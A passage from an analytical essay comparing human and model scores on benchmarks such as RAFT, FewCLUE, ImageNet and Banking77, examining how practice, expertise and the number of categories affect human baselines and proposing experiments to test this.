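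The people averaged a macro F1 of 0.735, against 0.627 for GPT-3, and scored higher on eight of the eleven tasks. The examples did help GPT-3. Without them it averaged 0.292, which is lower than the 0.331 averaged by a program that always gives the most common label.

Alex and colleagues expected that a model would need substantial advances to pass the crowd workers. It happened the next year. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, reported that their method, T-Few, had scored 75.8 on RAFT against the people's 73.5, and called this super-human performance. Here are the scores by task, as macro F1 on a scale of 100:

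| RAFT task | What the test-taker decides | People | GPT-3 | T-Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE Corpus | whether a sentence from a medical report concerns a drug's harmful effects | 83.0 | 68.6 | 80.4 |
| Banking77 | which of 77 kinds of query a bank customer has sent | 60.7 | 29.9 | 69.5 |
| NeurIPS impact statements | whether a statement mentions a harmful use of the research | 85.7 | 67.9 | 83.3 |
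| OneStopEnglish | which of three reading levels an article has | 64.6 | 43.1 | 67.6 |
| Overruling | whether a sentence overturns an earlier legal decision | 91.7 | 93.7 | 95.0 |
| Semiconductor organisations | whether a body is a university, a company or a research institute | 90.8 | 76.9 | 91.5 |
| Systematic review | whether a paper belongs in a review about charitable giving | 46.8 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
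| TAI safety research | whether a text counts as research on the safety of transformative AI | 60.9 | 65.6 | 73.6 |
| Terms of Service | whether a clause may be unfair to consumers | 62.7 | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| TweetEval Hate | whether a tweet is hate speech against immigrants or women | 72.2 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| Twitter complaints | whether a tweet contains a complaint | 89.7 | 82.1 | 87.9 |
| Average | | 73.5 | 62.7 | 75.8 |

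T-Few starts from T0, a language model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. At certain points in the network, T0 passes on a list of numbers x. T-Few multiplies each number in x by the matching number in a learned list l and passes on the result, l ⊙ x. An entry of 2 in l doubles the matching number in x, and an entry of 0 sets it to zero. Training on the 50 examples changes only the l lists, which add few parameters, and leaves T0's own parameters unchanged. It raises the probability of the correct label and, on every task except Banking77, also lowers the probability of the wrong ones.

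Liu and colleagues say that training T-Few on one dataset takes half an hour on a single chip and costs about $2. Training runs for 1,000 steps with 8 examples in each, so with 50 examples, the model goes over each one about 160 times. People had the same examples but used them differently. A worker may well have glanced at the sheet only when an item looked doubtful.

T-Few was ahead on seven tasks and people on four, and T-Few's average lead was 2.3 points. With 100 test items per task, the human average has a standard error of at least 1.2 points (treating F1 roughly as if it were accuracy), so the lead is only suggestive. It also depends on TAI safety research and Terms of Service, where T-Few led by more than 12 points each. Without them, the averages over the other nine tasks are practically equal. Alex and colleagues had marked both as needing expertise that crowd workers lack, and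 they expected experts to set a higher baseline. On the review task, people scored lower than the program that always gives the most common label, which scores 49.3, so that result is weak evidence about who is better at screening papers.

The people were still almost 14 points ahead on hate speech, even though the instructions for that task were among the longest. But the simple prediction that people stay ahead when they and the models get the same number of task examples had failed.

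### What T-Few had learned before

T-Few was built on T0, which had already been trained on many labelled examples before T-Few saw its fifty per task. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, made T0 by fine-tuning a version of Google's T5 on a mixture of labelled datasets. They collected 62 English datasets covering 12 kinds of task, and volunteers wrote several prompts for each dataset to turn every labelled item into a plain English question with its answer. They held out four kinds of task for testing and trained T0 on the rest, which included question answering and spotting paraphrases. Some of the training datasets were so large that Webson and colleagues limited how often training sampled from any with more than 500,000 examples.

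Liu and colleagues then trained T-Few's new parameters on the same mixture before giving the model any RAFT tasks. This training took 100,000 steps of 16 examples each, or 1.6 million labelled examples counting repeats. That is 32,000 times the 50 examples in a RAFT training set.

T-Few's scores on the kinds of task held out from T0's training suggest how much this helped. The model that T0 started from averaged 49.6% on them with a few examples. T0 averaged 66.9% with no examples, and T-Few averaged 72.4% after fine-tuning on 20 to 70. Most of the improvement therefore came before the model had seen any examples of the task it was tested on. The comparison isn't clean, because the original model got its examples separately, in prompts, while T-Few trained on them. The extra training for the new parameters accounted for only 1.6 points.

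A critic could say that the comparison was unequal, because T-Few had been trained to sort texts into labelled categories on far more examples than any person could work through. RAFT's rules did allow training on other datasets. A defender would reply that the workers had probably done other labelling jobs too, and that the complaint about superhuman scores was about training on examples of the tested task itself. T0's training data left out datasets that needed specialist knowledge, and Liu and colleagues describe the RAFT tasks as completely unseen.

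The defender has the stronger argument about labelling conventions. T-Few could not have learned from other people's datasets where the makers of the Terms of Service dataset drew the line between fair and unfair clauses. It could learn that only from the instructions and the 50 examples, which the workers also had. The instructions even stated some of the conventions, for instance that a clause binding people to the terms merely because they use the service always counts as potentially unfair. T-Few still led by 12 points, and there are two possible explanations that don't involve extra examples of the task. T-Few may have learned more from the shared examples by going over them 160 times, or the legal language may have been too hard for the workers.

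But the critic is right that T-Few doesn't show a model learning a new job from 50 examples the way a person does. Webson and colleagues add that even ordinary pre-training text contains what are effectively labelled tasks, such as web pages of trivia questions with answers. Some of the labelled examples that fine-tuned models used to get for each task had moved to an earlier stage of training, where they could serve many tasks at once. This shift has gone much further in newer models that get only instructions.

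### When the people had the practice

Equal preparation can also help a model. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". One subject and verb (the man holds) sit inside another (the keys are), and each verb has to agree with its own subject. For each verb, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct and incorrect forms, such as "holds" and "hold", so guessing would be right half the time.

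When the inner sentence was short, as in "The keys that the man holds are", the models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb. With three more words between "man" and "holds", as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds", they were wrong more often than right, but only when the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural. A score below chance means that something biased the models towards the wrong form, and this happened at all four model sizes.

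The phrase "unlike humans" in the title rests on an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which people also found the inner verb harder than the outer one but stayed above chance. That experiment was in Italian, whereas the new one was in English. The people had also practised with feedback, while GPT-2 was only given the sentence to continue.

In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, made the conditions for models and people more similar by putting a simple prompt with a few example sentences before each test sentence. The prompt contained much less material than the people's training, but with it large language models consistently beat the human results and handled sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have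 done no better than chance on the hard sentences when they first saw them. If so, practice helped the people in roughly the way the prompt helped the models. Lampinen's models were much larger than GPT-2, though, so the study doesn't show how GPT-2 would have done with the same prompt.

The models must have learned English agreement in pre-training, since a handful of sentences can't have taught it to them. The examples more likely showed them what the task was. Other research on prompts supports this. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Min and colleagues that models can still do well when the examples in the prompt have the wrong labels, which would be odd if the models were learning the rule from those examples.

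## Do people score higher when they get more training?

If people score lower than models because they have seen too few labelled examples, they should catch up when they see more. Researchers have tested this much less often than they have tested how training examples affect models, since a model can go through thousands of examples in minutes and a person needs days of paid work. A couple of dozen examples seem to help people on tasks whose labels need explaining. On an image benchmark with 1,000 categories, one person beat the best model of the day after practising on 500 images, while another who had practised on 100 lost to it. Nobody seems to have trained people on thousands of items from a language benchmark.

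### From zero to thirty examples

Besides the workers who practised on 10, 20 or 30 examples for CLUES, Mukherjee and colleagues tested some who had only the task description:

| Task | No examples | 10 | 20 | 30 | Change from 0 to 20 | Change from 20 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 83.5 | 79.8 | 83.0 | 83.7 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| MNLI | 64.4 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 69.4 | +14.2 | −9.2 |
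| CoNLL03 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 89.7 | 87.4 | +4.3 | −2.3 |
| WikiANN | 82.2 | 81.4 | 83.5 | 82.6 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.6 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 73.5 | +5.8 | −2.9 |
| ReCoRD | 94.6 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 91.9 | −0.4 | −2.3 |

Averaged over the six tasks, people scored 80.1 with no examples and 84.2 with 20. More than half of that rise came from MNLI, and there was none on sentiment or ReCoRD, where Mukherjee and colleagues think people relied on what they already knew. MNLI probably gained the most because few people outside the field know when to label a pair of sentences a contradiction and when to label it neutral, whereas most already know what a favourable review is.

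On MNLI, seeing 20 examples closed about 60% of the gap between people's untrained score and the best fully trained model's 88.1. On sentiment, people scored between 80 and 84 however many examples they had seen, well below the best model's 100.

Oddly, scores fell on five of the six tasks when the number of examples rose from 20 to 30. One problem is that each score comes from a different group of three workers, so the table doesn't track anyone's progress. Differences in ability between the groups could make the examples look harmful or useful.

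Still, the MNLI workers with 30 examples don't look weak. They got 59 of 60 answers right on the 20 practice items that they shared with the previous group, which got 54. All three then scored close to 69% on the test, so one careless person can't explain the result. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the ten extra examples confused people, because on most tasks the workers did worse on those ten than on the first 20. On MNLI, however, they got only two of 30 answers wrong on the extra examples, compared with one of 60 on the first 20. That is weak evidence that confusion lowered their test scores by nine points. It seems just as plausible that their attention flagged over the 210 test items.

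### Practice with and without the answers

Random assignment deals with the problem of different groups much better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts each. In every pair, a person had written one text and OpenAI's GPT-4o the other, and participants had to say which was which. One group found out after each pair whether they had been right, while the other got their results only at the end.

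The people with immediate feedback became significantly more accurate. They also became better judges of their own answers, whereas people without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest. Milička and colleagues gave no hints about what to look for, so the participants had to work out the cues from the answers alone, much as a model does in fine-tuning. (The parallel with benchmarks is imperfect. Who wrote a text is a matter of fact, and a gold label may rest on a convention.)

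Researchers have also tried to teach people to spot fake hotel reviews. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) reports that fake reviews tend to contain more superlatives and more emotional words than genuine ones. In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022), crowd workers improved after a tutorial of ten reviews. They could learn from a computer's predictions and explanations as well as the correct answers, so it's unclear how much the labelled examples contributed.

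Practice without feedback appears to make people faster and more confident but to affect their labels less. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to label dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, using a list of 20 techniques such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. The dialogues had no gold labels, so nobody could tell the annotators when they were wrong.

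The second time, the annotators spent 5.9 minutes on a text instead of 6.6 and felt more certain of their answers. Their agreement with one another barely changed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, went from 0.319 to 0.327. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among psychologists and communication experts, and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among teachers, parents and teenagers. The labels may still have improved slightly. When Markiewicz and colleagues put 30 labelled dialogues into a model's prompt, the model did a little better on the remaining dialogues with the later labels than with the earlier ones.

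Long stretches of labelling may even do harm. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) follows three people who labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Their typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, with no matching change in quality. In later batches, they gave the same label to longer runs of tweets and disagreed more about which tweets were negative and which were neutral.

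### Crowd workers and experts

A person can also come to a test with expertise, meaning prior knowledge of the subject. It is easy to confuse expertise with practice, as Nangia and Bowman do when they discuss CoLA, the task about acceptable English sentences. Their crowd workers scored 66.4 by majority vote after 20 practice sentences. Five linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3, also by majority vote, in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018). Nangia and Bowman take the difference as a sign that people could score higher than the crowd workers did, particularly with more training.

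But the study of the PhD students mentions no practice round. The students had studied linguistics for years, and CoLA's sentences and most of its labels come from linguistics textbooks and articles, so in a sense they had already learned the labelling convention during their degrees. The gap is also small for the amount of data. The students judged only 200 sentences, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 points in accuracy and roughly 5 or 6 points on the correlation scale that CoLA uses. The crowd workers also judged different sentences from the students.

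However, the choice of people affects the reported gap between human and model scores. BigBird, the top model at the time, trailed the crowd workers by one point and would have trailed the linguists by six.

Even the linguistics students' majority answer contradicted the CoLA label on 13% of the sentences. On average, a student agreed with the majority on 93% of sentences but with CoLA on only 86%, so the students shared some judgments that differed from CoLA's labels. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two of the 13 percentage points to errors in scanning the original books, and the rest to missing context or differences in dialect. Training could perhaps teach someone a particular textbook author's dialect, but it wouldn't help with a sentence garbled in scanning.

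Declerck and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 participants at a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022. The task is to judge whether a word has the same sense in two texts. One item used "picture" for a writer's depressing account of life in Poland and for a man's idea of himself. Eighteen people thought the sense was the same, but the gold label is "different". The majority matched the gold label on three of the six items. Overall, 78 of the 149 answers (52%) matched, about what guessing would give.

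That is far below the official human baseline of 80, but the six items were probably harder than average, since Declerck and colleagues list three of them elsewhere as ambiguous or wrongly labelled. The participants knew about language technology but weren't necessarily dictionary makers, and they had no practice items. The study is good evidence that some WiC labels are debatable, but it didn't test whether a hundred labelled examples would have helped the participants.

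### Two people and a thousand categories

The best-known case in which preparation decided the result is a comparison on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark with 1,000 categories of objects and animals and 1.2 million training images. In ImageNet's yearly contest, a test-taker could name five categories for each image and made an error only if none of them was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) compared two people with GoogLeNet, the model that won that year's contest. The people chose from a list that showed each category's name next to 13 example images.

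| | Practice images | Test images | Person's error rate | GoogLeNet's error rate on those images | Share of the person's errors from overlooking the right category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A1 | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% | 24% |
| Annotator A2 | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% | 48.8% |

GoogLeNet would have had a superhuman score if A2 had been the only person tested, but it fell 1.7 points short of A1.

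The last column shows a problem that a model with a full training set doesn't have. People often missed the right category because they didn't know, or had forgotten, that it was on the list. Once someone pointed it out, it usually clearly applied. These errors added about 1.2 points to A1's error rate (24% of 5.1) and about 5.9 to A2's (48.8% of 12.0), so they account for roughly two thirds of the difference between the two. Russakovsky and colleagues found that these errors became rarer as an annotator got to know the categories.

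A1 and A2 both labelled 204 of the images. A1 got 193 right and A2 got 180, so A2's higher error rate wasn't due to harder pictures. But there was only one person at each level of practice, so A1 may have been better at the job regardless of practice.

Practice on the list would not have fixed all of A1's errors. In another 37% of them, A1 confused similar kinds of things, mostly animals, in a dataset with about 120 breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues expected specialists to help most with these errors.

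A1's 5.1% became the human baseline for ImageNet. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a model with an error rate of 4.94%, the first published result to beat that baseline. The paper noted that this didn't show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. The result is also weak evidence that the model was better than A1, because A1's error rate, measured on 1,500 images, has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the difference between the two rates.

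In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) prepared people much more thoroughly. Five of the researchers labelled the images themselves, because it was hard to persuade others to put in the time. They trained on 3,000 images and did drills with immediate feedback on dogs, monkeys and other difficult groups. They got help from an experienced dog show judge, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories, and could look at 100 example images of each category during the test. The test had 2,000 images and took a median of 36 hours.

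Half of the test images came from the original ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set collected in nearly the same way. Since many images fit more than one category, an answer counted as correct if it named any category that applied. On the original images, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%. The best model, which had been trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored 95.5%, and three of the five people beat it. All five beat it on the new images, scoring between 91.1% and 96.7% against the model's 89.6%. On the original images, the five also scored 3 to 9 points higher than the models that had prompted the superhuman claims in 2015.

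This is the strongest evidence that well-prepared people can overturn a model's lead. It comes with two caveats. Shankar and colleagues didn't test the five before training, so they can't say how much the training added. The labellers also helped to decide which answers counted as correct, although they couldn't see which answers were their own, and so they knew the labelling convention from the inside. (Three of them had seen the test images at an earlier stage, more than six months before. The other two had not, and both still beat the best model.)

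Most language benchmarks have two or three labels, too few for people to forget any, so practice has less room to improve scores in the way that separated A1 from A2. People still have to learn how the dataset's makers drew the line between labels, and the ImageNet results provide little evidence about how fast they learn this.

### An experiment that would settle it

Quora Question Pairs would be a good place to find out. BERT led people there by about nine points in accuracy, and Nangia and Bowman suspect that their workers could have learned the dataset's rule from more examples. An experiment could run as follows:

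1. Hire 40 people and give each of them 3,000 practice pairs from the published training set. A random half see the gold label after every answer. The other half never see it, which shows how much people gain from mere familiarity.
2. Before the practice, and again after 20, 100, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 pairs, give everyone 200 fresh pairs without feedback. Vary the order of these test blocks between people, so that no stage gets the easy ones.
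3. Fine-tune a model on the same practice pairs and test it at the same points.

Each person would label 4,200 pairs, which would take 17.5 hours at 15 seconds a pair. At $17 an hour, the rate GLUE paid for test items, that costs about $300 a person, or $12,000 for everyone. A task with longer texts, such as BoolQ, would cost more, about $48,000 if each question took a minute. These sums leave out platform fees and bonuses for accuracy. The bonuses would be worth paying, given how the tweet labellers behaved in their later batches.

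One person's score on 200 pairs has a standard error of nearly three points, but averaging over 20 people would reduce the sampling noise to below one point. Differences between people would add more noise, though probably not enough to hide a nine-point change. To compare the result with the old baseline of 80.4, researchers would also have to combine answers in groups of five, as Nangia and Bowman did.

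If the scores of the people who saw the labels rose towards BERT's 89.3 and the others' stayed near 80, a shortage of examples would explain most of the lead. If the scores of those who saw the labels levelled off at 83, that explanation would be doubtful, at least for the number of examples a person can get through. The model might then be reading the questions better, or it might be using regularities in the labels that are too weak for people to notice in 3,000 pairs. A few careful readers could look for such regularities in the pairs that only the model gets right.

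## Why do people score lower when there are many categories?

People tend to do worst on the benchmark tasks with the most categories. This is most likely because long lists contain overlapping categories, and people have to guess how the dataset's makers separated them. They can't learn this from a few dozen labelled examples, which may leave out many of the categories. Limits on memory and attention probably cause some errors too, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

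The pattern is easiest to see in Chinese. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *CLUE*, put together nine Chinese-language tasks in the style of GLUE. A year later, a team with several of the same members, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *FewCLUE*, cut down six of these for testing models with few examples and added three new ones. People averaged 82.5% on FewCLUE:

| FewCLUE task | What the test-taker decides | Categories | People | Best few-shot or zero-shot model | People, without lucky guesses |
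|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUEWSC | whether a pronoun and a noun refer to the same thing | 2 | 98.0 | 58.7 | 96 |
| EPRSTMT | whether a product review is positive | 2 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 80 |
| BUSTM | whether two sentences mean the same | 2 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 76 |
| CSL | whether the keywords listed for a scientific abstract are all genuine | 2 | 84.0 | 62.9 | 68 |
| OCNLI | whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 3 | 90.3 | 66.2 | 85 |
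| CHID | which idiom fills a gap | 7 | 87.1 | 65.6 | 85 |
| TNEWS | which section a news headline belongs to | 15 | 71.0 | 56.4 | 69 |
| CSLDCP | which discipline a scientific abstract belongs to | 67 | 68.0 | 59.9 | 68 |
| IFLYTEK | what kind of app a description is about | 119 | 66.0 | 57.6 | 66 |

(The text of the FewCLUE paper puts people at about 60% on the two longest lists, but its results table gives 68 and 66.)

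The last column allows for guessing. Someone who guesses between two labels will be right half the time, while a guess among 119 is almost never right. If a person knows the answer to a share k of the items and picks at random on the rest, the score on a task with n categories is s = k + (1 − k)/n, so

k = (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

People's raw scores averaged 89.6 on the six tasks with up to seven categories and 68.3 on the other three, a gap of 21 points. The correction reduces the gap to 14 points. By the corrected scores, people knew the answer about as often on CSLDCP, which has 67 categories, as on CSL, which has two.

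There is also less evidence than there appears to be, because FewCLUE took its human scores for TNEWS and IFLYTEK from CLUE, so the two benchmarks provide only three separate results on long lists. For CLUE's own scores, three annotators practised on 30 to 50 items, discussed their mistakes, and then labelled 100 test items. On IFLYTEK, they individually scored 50, 54 and 80, so one of them managed the 119 categories quite well. Xu and colleagues also deliberately made TNEWS and IFLYTEK harder. They trained a small model on three quarters of the data, removed the items that were easy for it from the remaining quarter, and did this for each quarter in turn. Items that are easy for a small model are probably easy for people too, so removing them would have lowered human scores on the tasks with long lists.

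Although people found these tasks difficult, the models didn't outscore them on either one. After fine-tuning on 53,300 headlines, the best model in CLUE scored 59.5 on TNEWS, more than 11 points below people. On IFLYTEK, the best model scored 63.0 after training on 12,100 examples. That is three points below people, a gap within the sampling error for 100 items.

The results were different on Banking77, RAFT's task with 77 kinds of bank query, where people scored 60.7, GPT-3 29.9 and T-Few 69.5 with 50 examples. Models trained on the full training set do far better. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, who created the dataset, got 93.7% with BERT in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020). The highest score that Song, Naseem and Yuan compared in *DeepOpen* (2026) is 94.9%.

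The gap between 60.7 and 94.9 is somewhat exaggerated, because the first figure is macro F1 and the second is accuracy. RAFT's workers labelled 100 queries, so most categories had one or two test items and about 20 probably had none. One mistake can then lower the F1 of two categories, the right one and the one the worker chose. The workers' accuracy was probably higher than 60.7%, perhaps nearer 70%.

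### Fifty examples for 77 categories

Suppose that all 77 categories are equally common and someone draws 50 examples at random. Each example misses a given category with probability 76/77, so the expected number of categories with no example is

77 × (76/77)^50 ≈ 40

Fifty random examples cover about 37 categories, and 26 of those get only one example. It would take about 380 random examples, on average, to see every category at least once. If some categories are more common than others, 50 examples cover even fewer categories.

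The full training set has 10,003 queries, or about 130 per category. BERT got most of its accuracy from the first 10 of each. Casanueva and colleagues report 83.4% accuracy with 10 examples per category, 90.0% with 30, and 93.7% with the full set. But even 10 per category is 770 examples, 15 times as many as RAFT's workers had.

RAFT's instructions for Banking77 say only that the text is a banking query and that the worker should put it in one of the 77 categories. Workers therefore had to rely on the category names, the 50 examples and web searches. For unfair contract terms, by contrast, the instructions go through each type of clause.

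The category names probably helped more than the examples did. Alex and colleagues also tested a version of AdaBoost that used only the words and phrases in the 50 labelled examples, and it scored 2.3. BART, a language model trained on MNLI, was given the category names but no examples and scored 33.2, slightly more than GPT-3. A reader can learn nearly everything about a category from a name like "change_pin". Examples are needed only where the names leave doubt, as with "card_arrival" and "card_delivery_estimate", and 50 random examples will miss many of those cases.

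Missing categories are probably not the whole problem. People scored 71 on TNEWS, even though it has only 15 categories and 30 to 50 practice headlines would miss one or two at most. RAFT's organisers could test this more directly, with little effort, by splitting the 100 Banking77 test queries into those whose category appears among the 50 examples and those whose category doesn't, then comparing the workers' accuracy on the two groups. With about 50 queries in each group, a difference of 20 points or more would stand out.

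A category can also have too few examples when a task has only two categories. On RAFT's literature review task, people scored 46.8, less than the 49.3 that a program gets by rejecting every paper. The program's score implies that only about 3% of the papers belonged in the review, or five or six of the 200 that people labelled. Since macro F1 weights both categories equally, half of the score depended on those few papers. The scores that Alex and colleagues report for the 50 labelled examples imply that only one of them was a paper that belonged, so the workers had written criteria but just one such example to learn from.

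People scored about as low on two other RAFT tasks, AI safety research and unfair contract terms, as they did on Banking77. Those two tasks have only two categories each but require expertise, so a long list of categories is not the only cause of low scores.

### An experiment with a shorter list

The best way to test whether long lists cause errors is to change the list and keep the items the same. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) came close to this at IBM in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*. They asked 54 experienced crowd workers to sort questions from phone customers into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints" and "Swap Device". One group saw the whole list in alphabetical order. The other two saw the five categories that a model rated most likely, with bars showing its confidence, and could click to see the rest. The model was stronger for one of these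 two groups than for the other.

| | Whole list | Five suggestions, weaker model | Five suggestions, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | – | 44% | 59% |
| How often the five included the right category | – | 86% | 94% |
| People's accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Seconds per question | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

People with a shortlist were six or seven points more accurate, although only the gain with the weaker model was statistically significant. We can't attribute this difference to the shorter list alone, because participants also saw the model's top category and its confidence. People did much worse when they opened the full list (66% and 60%) than when they didn't (83% and 81%), but they presumably opened it for the harder questions.

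The group with the whole list is more informative. Before the test, each person labelled one typical question from every category and then saw the right answer with its guideline. During the test, they could point at a label to see its guideline. They got 28% of the questions wrong, although all of them agreed afterwards that it had been easy to find the label they were looking for.

So people can do badly even when they have only 21 categories, with a definition and an example of each. The participants seem to have lacked practice in telling similar categories apart. The list included "Price Plan Inquiry", "Change Price Plan" and "International Rate Plan Inquiry", as well as three categories about roaming. Desmond and colleagues had chosen the most typical question in each category for practice, and typical questions give little idea of the boundaries between categories.

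There is little other evidence. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) notes that more label choices should in theory make a task harder, but that studies of labelling rarely use ten or more. A cleaner experiment would give people the same Banking77 queries with lists of 5, 20 or 77 categories, always including the right one. The wrong options on the shorter lists would be the right category's closest neighbours for half of the people and random categories for the other half. If people did nearly as badly with four close neighbours as with the full list, the cause would be overlap between categories. If accuracy fell steadily as random options were added, the length of the list would matter in itself.

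### Memory, time and attention

Psychologists have studied several human limits that might help explain why people score lower with many categories. Most of the classic experiments used tasks quite unlike labelling, and some of the limits apply poorly to it.

The best-known limit on how many categories people can tell apart is about seven, from George Miller's 1956 essay *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. The essay reviews experiments in which people had to identify a tone by its pitch or a solution by its saltiness. They rarely confused four tones, but with five or more they often made mistakes. This limit applies to things that differ in only one respect. In another experiment Miller described, tones varied in six respects, including loudness, duration and location, and people could tell apart the equivalent of about 150. Bank queries differ in far more than six ways, so Miller's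 limit is no reason to expect people to struggle with 77 categories.

Miller also discussed how many items people can repeat back from memory, which is again about seven. In 2001, Nelson Cowan argued that the limit is nearer four when people can't rehearse or group the items. An annotator who can see the list doesn't have to remember all 77 names, but someone choosing between five kinds of failed payment has to keep in mind the query and what each category covers, which could well exceed four items. Definitions on the screen should help. People can also forget that a category exists when the list is long, as the ImageNet annotators did with 1,000 categories.

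Time is a weaker candidate. In the early 1950s, William Hick and Ray Hyman had people respond to one of several lights, and found that reactions slowed with the logarithm of the number of lights. In a common form of the rule, the time for n equally likely options is

T = a + b log₂(n + 1)

Going from 2 options to 77 raises the logarithm from 1.6 to 6.3, which adds 0.7 seconds at a typical b of about 0.15 seconds. The rule holds for people who already know where each option is. Newcomers take longer because they have to read down the list. In both cases, more options should make answers slower but not worse, unless people are in a hurry. The IBM participants had 18 seconds per question, and those with the whole list used about half of that.

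A better explanation is that people settle for an acceptable answer. In 1991, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick argued that when a question is hard and people have little ability or motivation to answer it, they often take the first reasonable answer they find. He and Duane Alwin had earlier shown survey respondents a list of 13 qualities in a child and asked for the most desirable. Respondents picked a quality more often when it was near the top. A long list of overlapping categories encourages the same shortcut, since the first label that fits may not be the one that fits best. If annotators do this, their wrong answers should tend to be higher on the list than the right ones, which researchers could check by shuffling the list for each person. Bonuses for accuracy ought to reduce the problem. The IBM participants got two cents for each correct label, so settling is a less convincing explanation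 of their errors than it would be for workers on a flat rate.

Anchoring is the pull of a number or answer that people have just seen. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65 before people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. A person setting a human baseline usually sees no suggested answer and so has little to anchor on, but anchoring is a concern when suggestions are shown. Desmond and colleagues found that when the top suggestion was wrong, people still chose it 11% of the time with the weaker model and 26% with the stronger one. They suspect that people trusted the better model too much. But the stronger model's mistakes may have come on harder questions, where people would have chosen the same wrong category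 unaided.

Fatigue probably explains little of the difference in scores between short and long lists of categories. In Norman Mackworth's experiments from the 1940s, people who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. A hundred short queries at ten seconds each take only 17 minutes. Annotators also labelled 100 items on most of the two-category tasks, so a long list would tire them more only if it slowed them down on each item. The tweet labellers' growing runs of identical labels suggest that fatigue matters more in larger jobs.

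### Categories that overlap

People disagree about borderline cases even in ordinary categories. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg reported in 1978 that 16 of 30 people counted a stroke as a disease and 14 didn't. When they asked again a month later, 11 had changed their minds. The participants didn't have a long list of categories to work through or remember.

Casanueva and colleagues acknowledge that some Banking77 categories partly overlap. One covers failed top-ups and another covers top-ups that the bank reversed, and a customer whose money is missing may not know which happened. Longer lists also contain many more pairs that someone could confuse. A task with n categories has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1 for two categories and 2,926 for 77. Most of those pairs are nothing alike, but if each category closely resembles only two others, a person still has 77 distinctions to learn from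 50 examples.

Tests of models can help to separate overlap from the length of the list. A model doesn't get bored or tired, and recent ones can easily fit 77 names in a prompt. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 small models on eight datasets of short requests, with the category names but no examples:

| Dataset | Subject | Categories | Average accuracy |
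|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | smart home | 7 | 80.7 |
| Curekart | health supplements | 20 | 36.4 |
| Sofmattress | mattresses | 20 | 37.8 |
| Powerplay11 | fantasy cricket | 53 | 29.9 |
| MASSIVE | voice assistant, 18 subjects | 60 | 43.2 |
| Banking77 | banking | 77 | 38.8 |
| MTOP | voice assistant | 117 | 34.8 |
| CLINC150 | general assistant, 10 subjects | 150 | 46.8 |

The models did best by far on the shortest list, but above seven categories there is no clear trend. They scored higher on CLINC150, whose 150 categories cover ten subjects, than on two shops' customer questions with 20 categories each. (These scores are lower than they might be, because the models had to reproduce a label exactly.)

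Fine-tuning gives a similar result. With 10 examples per category, BERT scored 91.9% on CLINC150 and 83.4% on Banking77. CLINC150 was easier even though it has more categories, presumably because a question about a flight is hard to mistake for one about a recipe. BERT was trained on more examples in total for CLINC150, but the same number per category.

MASSIVE has one category for requests to play music and another for questions about music. Mistaking the first for the second was the most common error for 21 of the 41 models, out of hundreds of possible confusions. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the labels are ambiguous, since models with very different designs made the same mistake. People probably make it sometimes too.

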